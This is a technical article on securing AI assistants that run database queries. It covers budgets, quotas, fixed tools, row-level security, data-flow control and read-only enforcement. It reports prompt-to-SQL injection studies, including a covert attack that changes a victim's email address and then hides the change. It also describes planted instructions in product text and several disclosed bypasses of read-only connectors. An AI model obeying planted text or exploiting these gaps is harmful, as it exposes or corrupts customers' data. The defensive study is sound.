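A money budget does little to stop an agent from copying a small, sensitive table. Copying the shop's customers 50 rows at a time would take 20,000 queries, or 5.6 hours at one query per second. If each query reads the whole half-gigabyte table, the 400 GiB task budget runs out after about 43,000 customers. But if the shop clusters the table by customer number, each query might read no more than BigQuery's minimum charge of 10 MiB. The whole copy would then cost $1.19 and stay within the budget.

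A row budget limits the copying directly. At 1,000 rows per user per day, one account would need 1,000 days to copy the table, though 100 accounts would need ten. Row counts are easy to keep, but an order fetched ten times counts as ten rows. Like a row cap, a row budget needs a token limit as well, because a query can combine many rows into one value.

The count must also include rows sent anywhere else the agent can read them, such as a file. In Argo-Bench, the query tool showed the model only the first 50 rows of a result but saved up to a million in a file, which the agent could open with Python. This design is sensible for analysis because it keeps large results out of the model's context. In the shop, though, the same tool could save every customer's record to the agent's working folder with a single query, and a budget that counted only the rows shown to the model would record just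 50 rows.

Counting distinct records measures exposure more closely. The connector keeps a list of the customer numbers that a user has already received, and only new ones count against the budget. An agent can check the same customer's order repeatedly without using up the budget. In the support chat, the limit could be one, since a customer normally needs only their own record. A manager investigating duplicate accounts might need several hundred. This budget is harder to implement because the connector has to find a customer number in each result, and the agent's query may not have selected one. The connector can refuse queries on the customers table that omit the customer number, unless they return only totals.

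A turn limit is the simplest budget to add, because the host already makes every call to the model. It stops endless loops. If each turn allows one 50-row query, a limit of 500 turns also caps exposure at 25,000 customers per task, though forty such tasks would still cover the whole table. If the model can send several queries in one turn, or write a script that does, the limit does little to restrict how much data leaves the database.

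The number of turns is also only a rough indicator of cost. In Argo-Bench, models that took more turns tended to have higher warehouse costs, but Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 197 turns per task and GPT-6 Sol only 38, with similar mean warehouse costs of $0.86 and $0.80. Gemini's queries were mostly small, at about 0.7 GB each. The 500-turn limit ended 56 of the 9,869 runs (0.6%), 43 of them by Muse Spark 1.3 and 13 by Gemini. Five hundred queries at the cap would have cost $61, so the turn limit did in principle limit the cost of a run, but to more than five times the cost of the most expensive one.

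### Daily quotas in BigQuery

Cloud providers offer their own budgets, which also cover queries that bypass the connector. Google Cloud describes daily quotas as the only way to restrict costs on BigQuery's default plan. Its billing budgets send email alerts but do not stop queries.

BigQuery can limit daily usage for a project (the unit Google Cloud uses to group resources and billing) and for each user in it. The project quota is 200 TiB a day by default, which costs $1,250 at list price, and users have no individual quota unless an administrator sets one. Under the default, the shop's loop of full scans would stop after 166 scans, in just under three hours, rather than running all night.

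BigQuery checks these quotas before a query runs, so a user with a 10 TB quota cannot run an 11 TB query, according to Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas*. A user who has exhausted a quota can still run the query from another project that has access to the data, according to the same page. The agent's account should therefore have permission to start queries in only one project.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about when a quota becomes available again. The page on custom quotas gives midnight Pacific Time, while the general page on quotas describes refills throughout the day, typically within minutes. If refills are gradual, an agent that keeps retrying after a refusal may soon get through again. A quota that starts full and refills steadily over 24 hours can also allow up to twice its size in that time. This might explain much of the excess in a complaint on Google Issue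 Tracker, where one user reported people querying around 43 TB a day under a 20 TB quota. The report is unconfirmed, but a company that relies on the quota as a hard limit should test whether the quota holds.

The per-user quota is the same for everyone in the project. Users on Google Issue Tracker have asked for separate limits because their scheduled jobs need far more data than people do. In the shop, a limit low enough to restrain the assistant could also stop the nightly script, even if they used separate accounts.

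BigQuery cannot set a quota for an individual agent, according to Google Cloud's *Manage BigQuery costs for Conversational Analytics API agents*, which covers Google's own data agents. Google suggests giving an expensive agent its own project, with a quota of, for example, 10 TiB a day in total and 1 TiB for each user.

A developer known as hugonissar, who maintains an open-source BigQuery connector, uses much lower limits: 100 MB per query for exploratory agents, 50 GB per user per day and 1 TB per day for the project. An agent sending 100 queries an hour, each just under the per-query cap, would reach the user quota in about five hours.

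### Limits that act late

Snowflake charges for running time in credits. Snowflake's *Working with resource monitors* describes a control that adds up the credits used by one or more virtual warehouses over a day, week or longer and suspends the warehouses when the total reaches a chosen threshold. The standard suspend action lets queries in progress finish, so a query that started just before the threshold could keep an extra-large warehouse running until the default two-day timeout and add almost $2,000 to the bill.

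A second action, "suspend immediately", cancels running queries, though the warehouses may still take time to shut down. Snowflake recommends leaving a margin, for example by acting at 90% of the quota, and warns that resource monitors are not meant for strict hourly control. The monitors also don't cover Snowflake's AI services, which need a separate limit.

Snowflake's per-user quotas, which its *10.29 Release Notes* (2026) announced as generally available in August, seem to suit agents better, but they are slow to count warehouse queries. Snowflake's *Per-user quotas* says it can take several hours after a query finishes to count its cost against the user. Snowflake automatically blocks only AI features. To block warehouse queries, an administrator has to write a procedure, which Snowflake triggers only on the monthly limit. Snowflake can also warn about projected overspending, but on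 a daily limit it makes no projection for roughly the first 12 hours.

The overspend from a late limit is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. For a loop that costs $450 an hour, like the shop's full scans, a four-hour delay lets through $1,800 and a full day lets through $10,800. Budget actions on AWS, Amazon's cloud, use billing data that can be 24 hours old, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). InfoQ recommends alerts on the actions that cost money, such as starting a large server, because AWS logs those within minutes. A connector that reserves the cost of each query avoids the delay.

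### When a quota stops other work

A shared quota limits the bill by stopping everyone who uses it. In Google's example, ten accounts share a project quota of 50 TB a day, and each has a personal limit of 10 TB. After each has used 4 TB, one automated account runs another 6 TB and reaches its limit. Another user then runs 4 TB more, which exhausts the project quota. BigQuery stops for all ten, although eight of them are still 6 TB below their personal limits.

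The same could happen in the shop over about $12 of queries. With a project quota of 2 TiB a day, a runaway agent could use 1,950 GiB in 13 queries at the 150 GiB cap. The remaining 98 GiB is too little for the March report, and once smaller queries use that up, the support chat cannot look up orders either. An attacker could cause this with an instruction hidden in a delivery note. If the shop loses more than $12 from an afternoon without reports or customer support, the quota would do more damage than the runaway queries.

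A separate project for the assistant would keep the nightly script and the colleagues' reports running. Separate projects for the managers' assistant and the support chat would also prevent one from stopping the other. With the 400 GiB task budget, it would take five runaway tasks, rather than one, to use up nearly all of the project's 2 TiB. The project quota would still limit queries that the connector missed.

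### Recorded bills

There is no well-sourced public case of an AI agent running up a large bill through warehouse queries. Each known case fits only part of that description.

HTTP Archive publishes data about websites on BigQuery. A thread on its forum, "Warning: $14,000 BigQuery Charge in 2 Hours", is about a real bill, though not one attributed to an AI agent. HTTP Archive replied that it could not limit such costs itself, because only the owner of the project that runs the queries can set the controls.

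InfoQ describes an agent that ran out of control, though the case involved servers rather than database queries. Its operator gave it full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan a hobbyist computer network. The agent chose five large servers and then repeatedly resubmitted its setup template, which duplicated them. The operator noticed a day later, after a charge of $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894. Other users estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

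*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the closest case, from a report by Google Cloud and its security business Mandiant. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail. A financial services company gave an agent read and write access to its billing databases to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. A corrupted empty value caused a formatting tool to fail, and the agent kept trying to correct the error. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a total cost of $50,000, and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. The charges were for calls to outside services rather than bytes scanned, but a cumulative budget works the same way for both. At an average of about $3.33 a call, a $100 budget would have run out after 30 calls, or roughly seven seconds.

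## Parameterised queries and pre-written tools

Caps and budgets limit how much an assistant consumes, but they don't stop a support chat from revealing a stranger's address, which takes almost no resources. To prevent that, the shop has to control what a query can retrieve. Web developers faced a similar problem long before language models, and their standard solution is the parameterised query, in which a developer fixes the structure in advance and the program supplies the values separately.

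### Parse, bind, execute

Suppose the shop's website looks up customers by surname, and a carelessly written program pastes the surname into the SQL between single quotation marks. This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to parse the remaining letters as SQL. An attacker can exploit this by typing a value that closes the quotation and continues with a command.

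A parameterised query has a placeholder where the surname would go:

```sql
SELECT customer_number, address
FROM customers
WHERE surname = $1
```

PostgreSQL handles it in three steps:

1. **Parse.** The program sends the SQL with the placeholder still in it. PostgreSQL checks the grammar, finds the table and columns, and works out that $1 must be text.
2. **Bind.** The program sends "O'Brien" in a separate message, and PostgreSQL stores it as the value of $1 without looking for SQL in it.
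3. **Execute.** PostgreSQL runs the statement and returns the matching rows.

By the time the value arrives, the database has already fixed which tables, columns and operations the statement uses. If someone types a command as their surname, the database searches for a customer with that surname and finds no match. Some client libraries instead neutralise any special characters and insert the values into the statement's text themselves. The protection then depends on how well the library neutralises those characters.

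Placeholders can stand only for values, so they can't protect a tool that lets the model choose which column to sort by. The developer has to check the column's name against a list of allowed names, because pasting it unchecked into the SQL would allow SQL injection. A safely bound value can still match far too many rows. In a search for partial names, a percent sign matches any text, so a staff tool that accepts one could return every customer.

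### When the model writes the whole statement

An assistant with an execute_sql tool supplies the entire statement, so the harmful part can be the structure. Suppose it leaves out the WHERE clause when changing one customer's address, as in the earlier example:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET address = $1
```

The connector can safely bind the new address in an update that still gives that address to every customer. Binding also doesn't prevent a query from selecting every customer's telephone number, and such a query may contain no values to bind.

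*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, the conference study by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues behind *Words Become SQL*, sets aside the traditional tools against SQL injection because they look for values that have escaped from a template, and a model that writes its own SQL has no template. The study's first recommendation to developers is to use parameterised queries or fixed interfaces instead of letting the model write SQL.

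### A fixed tool for the support chat

In the shop, a developer could write a tool called get_my_orders, with this SQL inside it:

```sql
SELECT order_number, order_date, amount, status
FROM orders
WHERE customer_number = $1
  AND order_date >= $2
  AND order_date < $3
ORDER BY order_date DESC
LIMIT 20
```

The tool takes two inputs from the model, a start date and an end date, which become $2 and $3. The model never supplies $1. The website identifies the customer at login, and the host then sends a signed token with every call, in a part of the request that the model does not write. The connector checks the token and binds the customer number from it to $1.

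If the model supplied the customer number as a third input, parameterisation would not protect other customers' data, because their numbers are also valid values. The model might pass on a wrong number by mistake or because the person in the chat claimed to be someone else. Google Cloud also recommends separating the user's identity from the inputs the model supplies. Its safe version of the support chat has a tool named lookup_active_order, and software outside the agent's control sets the user's identity in the query's filter.

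| | get_my_orders | execute_sql |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Two dates | A whole statement |
| Whose orders it can return | The logged-in customer's | Anyone's that the database role can read |
| Whether it can change data | No | Yes, if the role allows it |
| Most rows per call | 20 | As many as the connector allows |
| "Do I usually spend more in December?" | Only if the orders fit in 20 rows | Yes |

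Because the SQL never changes, a developer can also measure the load it puts on the database before release and limit the date range to keep that load low. The connector's role needs access only to the columns its tools use, which limits the damage if someone steals the connector's password and logs in directly.

### What planted text can still do

A fixed tool limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent the injection itself. If get_my_orders also returned delivery notes, an instruction hidden in a note would enter the model's context. The model could not read another customer's orders, but it could give a false answer or call any other tool it has, such as one that cancels orders.

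*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strict rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees. The table applies them to the shop.

| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What planted text can still do |
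|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks get_my_orders, and the website shows the result without returning it to the model | Nothing to the model, which never reads it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the values in the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each product description and returns only yes or no | Change the answer for that description |
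| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text and stores its output under a label, which the main model can pass on but not open | Change the stored output |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the data | Change the text that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the customer's message before the model writes up the result | Affect the answer, if the result contains it |

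Each pattern makes the assistant somewhat less useful. For an assistant that writes SQL, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting the model write the query and the code that analyses the result, without showing it the rows. A manager could still get a chart of March sales. But the model could not notice that half the dates were missing and try another query, and the ability to do this is much of what makes an agent useful for analysis.

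One design for a customer service chat uses software to compare each incoming message to a list of approved requests. The software wrongly blocks ordinary requests that the developers did not think of and that resemble nothing on the list.

### Row-level security

If the shop wants the assistant to write its own queries, it can have the database limit which rows those queries see. In PostgreSQL, an administrator switches on row-level security for the orders table and adds a policy:

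```sql
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
FOR SELECT
USING (customer_number = current_setting('shop.customer')::int)
```

The connector sets shop.customer to the logged-in customer's number before it runs the assistant's SQL. PostgreSQL then applies the condition to every row a query tries to read from the table. A request for all orders returns only that customer's orders, even if the model made a mistake or followed a planted instruction. If row-level security is on and no policy covers a user, PostgreSQL returns no rows.

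The policy protects customers' orders only if the setting it reads is correct. An assistant that writes free SQL could change shop.customer, just as it could raise its own statement timeout, and then see another customer's orders. To prevent this, the connector has to refuse commands that change settings, or the policy has to read the customer's identity from somewhere the assistant's role cannot write to. Connectors also often reuse one database connection for many customers, and if the connector doesn't update the setting, the next customer sees the previous customer's orders.

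Queries can bypass the policy in some cases. The table owner's account bypasses it, and the shop's connector still uses that account. A view, which is a saved query that people can use like a table, can also bypass it. By default, a view reads its tables with the permissions of the view's owner, so one that the tables' owner created can return everybody's rows.

Row-level security can also produce wrong answers, because it hides rows from query results without raising an error. If a customer asks for the shop's bestseller, the assistant may count only the orders it can access and name the product that this customer buys most. The tool's description should state that the tool returns only one customer's data.

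Columns need separate permissions, but these can block legitimate questions. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a model may use tables or columns the user is not allowed to see, even when the user is entitled to the answer. If the assistant's role cannot read telephone numbers and the model selects every column of the customers table, PostgreSQL rejects the whole query. The model then has to try again with only the columns it needs.

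### Query rewriting

Software in the connector or gateway can add the row filter instead. It parses the assistant's SQL and replaces each sensitive table with a smaller query that contains only the permitted rows. In the shop, a request for every address would become:

```sql
SELECT address
FROM (SELECT * FROM customers WHERE customer_number = 5) AS c
```

Here, 5 is the logged-in customer's number. Rewriting works on databases that lack row-level security. The assistant cannot change the customer number with a SET command because the connector writes it into each query.

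Query rewriting is weaker than row-level security in other ways. Someone has to list every table that holds personal data, and the rewriter has to parse the SQL exactly as the database does. PostgreSQL has functions that run a query passed to them as text, so a rewriter that checks only for table names would miss a table named inside that text. Anyone who logs in without the connector also avoids the rewriting, whereas row-level security would still apply to them. A shop whose database supports row-level security should use that first and add rewriting as an extra layer.

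### Seven attacks on a test chatbot

To measure how well prompt rules protect a database, Pedro and colleagues built a job-listing website with a chatbot that could run any SQL statement. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular framework for building assistants. They tried seven attacks, running each 20 times. Where possible, they tested both a simple version of the chatbot, which ran one query per question, and an agent, which could run several.

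| Attack | Did the prompt forbid it? | Success, simple version | Success, agent | LangShield defences that stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete tables | No | 100% | 100% | Query filter |
| Change records | No | 100% | 100% | Query filter |
| Copy out a table | No | 100% | 100% | Rewriting, preloading |
| Change data despite a ban | Yes | 100% | 100% | Query filter |
| Read another user's data despite a ban | Yes | 100% | 100% | Rewriting, preloading |
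| Falsify answers through planted text | Not specifically | 100% | 60% | LLM guard |
| Change another user's email address through planted text | Yes | Not possible | 100% | Query filter, LLM guard |

With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot ran whatever anyone requested. Rules in the prompt stopped a blunt attempt to delete a table, but a reworded one succeeded in every run. Changing a victim's email address is the most serious attack for a real business, because whoever controls the address can reset the victim's password. The attack needs two queries, one to change the address and one to answer the victim's original question so that nothing looks wrong.

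The prompt-rule and planted-text attacks also worked on other models. Five of the seven models in the study could run both versions of the chatbot reliably, and every attack worked on all five. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the email attack only partly succeeded. It changed the address, but the model either revealed the change in its answer or kept sending UPDATE queries in a runaway loop.

### Five real applications

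Pedro and colleagues also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, giving each up to three hours per application. Most of the applications ran with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack.

An automated tester did less well. Pedro and colleagues trained a small model to write attack prompts and allowed it 40 attempts per combination. It broke 11 of the 23 combinations, or 48%. It succeeded against 9 of the 11 that used GPT-3.5 but only 2 of the 12 that used GPT-4, while the analysts broke all 12. A company that relied on the automated test would have concluded that moving to GPT-4 had nearly solved the problem.

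Two applications avoided some attacks through their design. Dataherald's code refused any statement that changed data, so neither the direct write attack nor the email attack could work. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, which also ruled out the email attack.

In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that public reports of customer databases destroyed in this way are still rare, and suggest this is partly because disclosure is limited. But they list recorded vulnerabilities in popular frameworks, including cases where attackers got past supposedly read-only tools.

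### How well LangShield worked

LangShield is a set of four defences that Pedro and colleagues added to LangChain. A query filter allows only approved kinds of statement, such as SELECT. Query rewriting adds row filters as described above. Preloading puts the user's own data into the prompt, so the model has less need to query the database. The LLM guard is a second model, without database access, that reads query results before the assistant does and stops the process if they seem to contain instructions.

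Together the defences stopped all the attacks in the study, but Pedro and colleagues measured a catch rate only for the guard. For the other three, they report which types of attack each one stops. The filter took an average of 0.7 milliseconds per query and rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds, which nobody would notice in a chat. Preloading is a weaker barrier than it appears in the table, because a model that still has a query tool can use it. It protects other customers' data reliably only if the developer removes that tool.

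Pedro and colleagues tested three versions of the guard on 60 planted prompts written by their analysts. With GPT-3.5 as the guard, the catch rate was 55% when it saw only the query results, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and 100% when it also had to write down its thoughts before deciding. GPT-4 did slightly worse with each addition, at 98%, 95% and 93%, but the total drop was about three prompts. Rebuff, a general detector of prompt injection, caught 78% with GPT-3.5 and 80% with GPT-4.

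The perfect score somewhat overstates how well the guard works, because Pedro and colleagues chose the best version after seeing its results on those same 60 prompts. They then tested it on 1,120 prompts, many of which a model had produced by rewriting earlier ones. It caught 99.55% and missed about five, or one in 224. A merchant who can post hundreds of product descriptions could make that many attempts, and could also write text designed to fool the guard, which this test did not include.

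The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results that GPT-4 had made up. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%, or 20 false blocks a day in a support chat with 1,000 daily lookups. Real customer messages and product descriptions are also likely to be stranger than made-up ones.

Running the guard on all 60 prompts took 147 seconds. Adding a small, fast classifier that checked each row first, and called the larger model only if it found nothing, cut this to 64 seconds. Pedro and colleagues report an average of 0.43 seconds per check, but 64 seconds over 60 prompts is about 1.07 seconds each. Dividing by the 150 harmless results instead would give their figure. Either delay is acceptable in a chat but would add up for an agent that runs a hundred queries.

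### Tests on newer models

All seven models in the P2SQL study date from 2023, so its success rates don't show how often the same attacks would work now. Newer tests of related attacks give little reason to rely on the model alone.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes an attack through an agent's long-term memory. A planted document led the agent to save an attacker's rule, which it followed in a later session. GPT-5.1 sent data to the attacker in all ten runs. An earlier version of the test had a bug that discarded the rule before the agent could save it, and with the bug restored, the same model leaked nothing in ten runs. A low attack success rate can therefore mean the test is broken, so a company should confirm that its test attacks work on an unprotected assistant before trusting a good result.

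In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) tested five newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on four sets of agent tasks such as shopping and handling medical records. Without defences, the average attack success rate ranged from 30% to 74% across the four sets. The tasks involve many kinds of tool, and the results don't report harmful SQL separately.

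### Data-flow control

The main purpose of *Environment Steering* was to test data-flow control, which lets the agent write its own queries but restricts how data may move. The database can in principle trace each row of a result to the stored rows it came from. A policy sets a condition on those source rows, and the software removes any result that fails it.

Suppose the shop lets merchants ask about average order values, provided that each figure covers at least ten customers. Row-level security cannot express this rule, because it decides separately whether a user may read each row. Under data-flow control, a merchant's assistant might write a query for the average on each day, and the software would add a last line to it:

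```sql
SELECT order_date, AVG(amount)
FROM orders
GROUP BY order_date
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT customer_number) >= 10
```

Days with fewer than ten customers are omitted from the result. If the assistant queries the average per customer instead, every group contains one person, so the result is empty.

Tracing every row normally slows a database severely. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, avoid this by building only the necessary check into the query, as in the example. On five database systems, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, their software added almost no running time on average to a standard set of business queries.

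They also tested a rule about the order in which records may change state, like the shop's rule that an order needs a return before a refund. Of 1,000 updates, 30% broke the rule. The database check blocked all of those and allowed the rest. GPT-5.2 did the same when asked to judge each update, but took roughly a hundred times as long. On a rule this simple, the advantages of the database check are that it is faster and that no wording can make it allow an exception.

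The software checks each query separately, so an assistant can get around rules about averages by combining results. For example, one query might show that 11 customers with one order each spent an average of $40, and another that ten of them spent an average of $38. The totals are $440 and $380, so the eleventh customer spent $60, even though both queries satisfy the rule. The method also doesn't yet cover some kinds of SQL, such as recursive queries.

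### Policies on an agent's actions

*Environment Steering* extends the idea from queries to everything an agent does. The software treats each tool call as a new row in a table and checks where its values came from before the call runs. For example, if a customer asks to reorder a shirt, the policy allows only a product from that customer's order history, so an advertisement the agent reads cannot add something else to the basket.

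With these policies, the average attack success rate fell to between 0.2% and 14%. Summers and colleagues compared data-flow control with nine existing defences on one set of shopping, programming and everyday tasks, using the model Qwen3 235B. The existing defences either stopped most attacks but kept the agent from finishing many tasks, or preserved its usefulness but let many attacks through. Data-flow control stopped every attack, and the agent completed 61% of its tasks, the highest share of any method.

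The wording of refusals accounted for much of that usefulness. When the software ended a task at the first violation, the completion rate fell by 36.2 points compared with no defence. When it allowed another attempt but reported only that the agent had violated a security policy, the rate fell by 10.5 points. When it identified the failed rule and the data the agent should use, the rate rose by 6.5 points. Attack success was close to zero in all three cases, so the detailed messages did not weaken the protection.

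In the comparison with nine defences, many attacks sat in the same document as information the agent needed, so the policies could not separate them by source. For these, the policies used a language model to look for planted instructions, and that check can fail in the same ways as LangShield's guard. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote most of the policies separately for each task, using examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. Some policies were too strict, and on one set of office tasks they blocked safe actions and lowered Kimi K2.5's completion rate. The method also depends on the user being honest, so it would not stop a customer who attacks the support chat directly.

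### The dispute over flexibility

Supporters of fixed tools and of data-flow control disagree about how much freedom an agent needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they prefer narrower agents that can. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers and colleagues object that such designs restrict agents to pre-written queries, so developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks might need. They want to let agents send any query and have the database prevent harmful results.

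With data-flow control, developers no longer have to predict every useful question, but someone has to predict every harmful use of the data. If the shop forgets to write a tool, a customer gets no answer and contacts a person, whereas a forgotten policy may let the assistant show that customer someone else's address, possibly without anyone noticing. Missing tools are also easier to find than missing policies, because the shop can log the questions its assistant could not answer and write tools for the common ones.

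A semantic layer offers a compromise. It is a catalogue that defines business terms such as "sales" once, along with the permitted ways to combine tables. In some products, the model requests a measure, a grouping and a range of dates, and ordinary software turns the request into SQL. The shop's developers would need to foresee only the terms "sales", "region" and "date", not the question "What were sales by region in March?" *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) notes that such a layer can also include row and column permissions.

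The best figures on these layers measure accuracy. Dave and colleagues report that when LinkedIn gave its assistant a detailed map of its tables, documents and past queries, the share of correct or nearly correct answers rose from about 9% to about 48%, and references to tables or columns that don't exist fell from about 23% to about 1%. LinkedIn's model still writes the SQL itself, so these figures don't show how well a semantic layer resists attacks.

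For the shop, the choice depends on who is asking. Customers in the support chat ask a small number of predictable questions, and any customer could be an attacker, so the chat should have tools like `get_my_orders` and no `execute_sql`. Managers ask less predictable questions, so a semantic layer or free SQL suits them better. Row filters would give little protection for managers' queries, because managers are allowed to see every order. The greater danger is that their assistant follows an instruction planted in a product description and changes the data, so its database access should be read-only.

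## Read-only access and how it is enforced

A read-only assistant can query data but cannot change it. Developers commonly enforce this by searching each query's text for forbidden words, analysing its structure with a parser, running it inside a read-only transaction, or logging the assistant in with a database role that has no write privileges. A connector's "read-only mode" may use any of the first three, so it is hard to tell from the name alone how strong the protection is.

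| Method | What does the enforcing | What it must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | The connector, by searching the text | Every command and function that can cause a change, however someone writes it |
| Parser with an allowlist | The connector, by analysing the statement | Every part of the statement, read exactly as the database reads it |
| Read-only transaction | The database, until the transaction ends | The query must not be able to end the transaction |
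| Role without write privileges | The database, on every statement | The role's privileges, including any it gains through functions or other roles |

### Keyword checks

The simplest check accepts any query that begins with SELECT. ExecuteAutomation's database connector used this check, and a researcher showed in 2025 that it did not keep the connector read-only. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes two gaps. The connector accepted several statements in one message but required only the first to be a SELECT. A single SELECT can also call functions, some of which change data or end other users' sessions. The entry, also known as CVE-2025-59333, covers every version up to 1.1.0 and lists no fixed version. It advises refusing chained statements and restricting the database account's permissions.

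Other statements can also change the database even though their first word suggests they only read from it. In PostgreSQL, SELECT INTO creates a table. EXPLAIN only estimates a query's cost, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the statement, even if it is a DELETE.

Other connectors search the whole text of a query for forbidden words such as UPDATE and DROP. AWS Labs, which publishes Amazon's open-source tools, used such a list in its PostgreSQL connector. In September 2026, AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) that the list was incomplete. An attacker could change data through a connector in read-only mode by planting SQL in text that a logged-in user later gave to the assistant. A security blog's article on the patch, also titled *CVE-2026-85787*, explains that the list blocked the SET command but not the function that changes the same settings from inside a SELECT.

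Version 1.1.7 added that function to the list, blocked functions that connect to other databases, and closed gaps in how the check handled quoted names and comments. AWS Labs released it on 25 June, 71 days before the disclosure, so users who updated promptly already had the fix. The same version fixed a worse flaw, which AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed five days after the first. An attacker could use planted text to run operating system commands on the database server, but only where a company managed that server itself and had given the connector a superuser role or one with permission to run programs.

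Longer lists of blocked keywords can still miss dangerous queries. Langroid, a framework for building agents, added a text pattern to block a PostgreSQL function that reads files on the server. According to a later advisory, which OffSeq reproduces, the same function call could be written in forms the pattern did not match. Keyword checks can also block harmless queries. If a manager asks how many drop earrings the shop sold, a check for the word DROP may reject the resulting query.

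### Parsers with an allowlist

A parser breaks a query into its grammatical parts, so it can distinguish a DROP command from the word "drop" in a product name. The connector then checks the type of statement and the functions it calls against a list of permitted ones, and refuses everything else. If the developer forgets to list a harmless function, the connector wrongly blocks queries that use it. This is safer than using a list of forbidden words, where forgetting a harmful function allows queries to call it.

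The connector has to apply the allowlist everywhere a function can appear. The restricted mode of Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source connector from Crystal DBA, combined an allowlist with a read-only transaction. But according to VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function*, versions up to 0.3.0 did not check functions in the FROM clause, the part of a query that normally names its tables. An assistant could therefore call a function that reads files on the database server, where an attacker might find passwords or encryption keys. The read-only transaction did not prevent this, because reading a file changes nothing in the database.

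The fix is to also check function names in the FROM clause. *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (Callahan, 2026) reports that George Chen disclosed the flaw on 6 June and that a fix was still under review in early September. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) cites an issue in the project's public repository as the original report. In early December, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* still listed no fixed version. Until one is released, users can protect the server's files by giving the connector a role that has no permission to read them.

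### Read-only transactions

In a read-only transaction, the database rejects writes, so the connector no longer has to detect them. The connector opens the transaction, runs the assistant's query and rolls the transaction back. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists what the database rejects, including INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE on ordinary tables, every CREATE, ALTER and DROP command, and changes to permissions. The database also rejects these commands when a function runs them.

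Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server, a connector it published as an example for other developers, relied on a read-only transaction to block writes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the connector did not limit the assistant to one statement at a time. The assistant could therefore send a command that ended the read-only transaction, followed by a write. The write took effect immediately, so the connector's later rollback could not undo it. A customer in a support chat could have caused this by asking the assistant to run such commands, because the connector did not check what the model sent.

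The repaired connector sends the query as a prepared statement. PostgreSQL handles this with the same parse step it uses for parameterised queries, which accepts only one statement. The connector also closes its database connection after every call so that a changed setting cannot affect the next user.

A researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog found it independently and reported it in April 2025 with a patch, which the software company Zed Industries applied to its own version of the connector eight days later. Anthropic fixed its source code and archived the project on 29 May, but did not publish a fixed package. In August, six weeks after Anthropic had deprecated the package, people and automated systems were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week from npm, a public software library, and downloading a version for Docker,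 a system for running packaged software, about 1,000 times a week. Download counts don't measure how many of these copies were connected to important data, but they show that a fix in the source code may never reach the software's users.

Ten months after Datadog's report, the same weakness appeared in the AI assistant of pgAdmin, a widely used program for managing PostgreSQL. OSV's *CVE-2026-12045* (2026) explains that an attacker could plant the text in any row or comment the assistant might read. In response, pgAdmin's developers added a parser that accepted only a single statement beginning with one of six permitted words.

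That parser and PostgreSQL differed on where some quoted text ended. According to *CVE-2026-17351 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the parser could find one harmless SELECT where PostgreSQL found four statements, including one that ended the transaction. The developers next tried requesting a prepared statement, as Anthropic's repair does, but the software that connected pgAdmin to PostgreSQL ignored the request under pgAdmin's default settings. The final version forces prepared statements on the assistant's own connection. In a test on PostgreSQL 18, the attack succeeded with the default setting and failed with the new one. pgAdmin (2026) released the repair in August. A connector's developers should run this kind of test with their users' settings, because the earlier attempt looked correct in the code.

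### Sessions that cannot be unlocked

A connector could avoid these problems if it could make a whole database session read-only and lock that setting. PostgreSQL can make new transactions read-only by default, but the session can change the setting back. Arye (August 2025) proposed a lock to PostgreSQL's developers in *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, arguing that creating special roles for agents is cumbersome and that people often want to reuse an existing role on a read-only connection.

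In the discussion that Arye started, Bruce Momjian called a locked read-only session a fundamental feature that the database should have by default. Peter Eisentraut objected that read-only mode is a property of a transaction and that PostgreSQL already has a separate system for controlling access, which developers should improve if it falls short. Greg Sabino Mullane made a similar objection on PostgreSQL's mailing list in March 2026, advising anyone with an untrusted agent to create a role for it. The disagreement is partly about convenience. A separate role is the cleaner design, but a developer who can't create roles has to ask an administrator, and may connect the assistant with an existing account instead.

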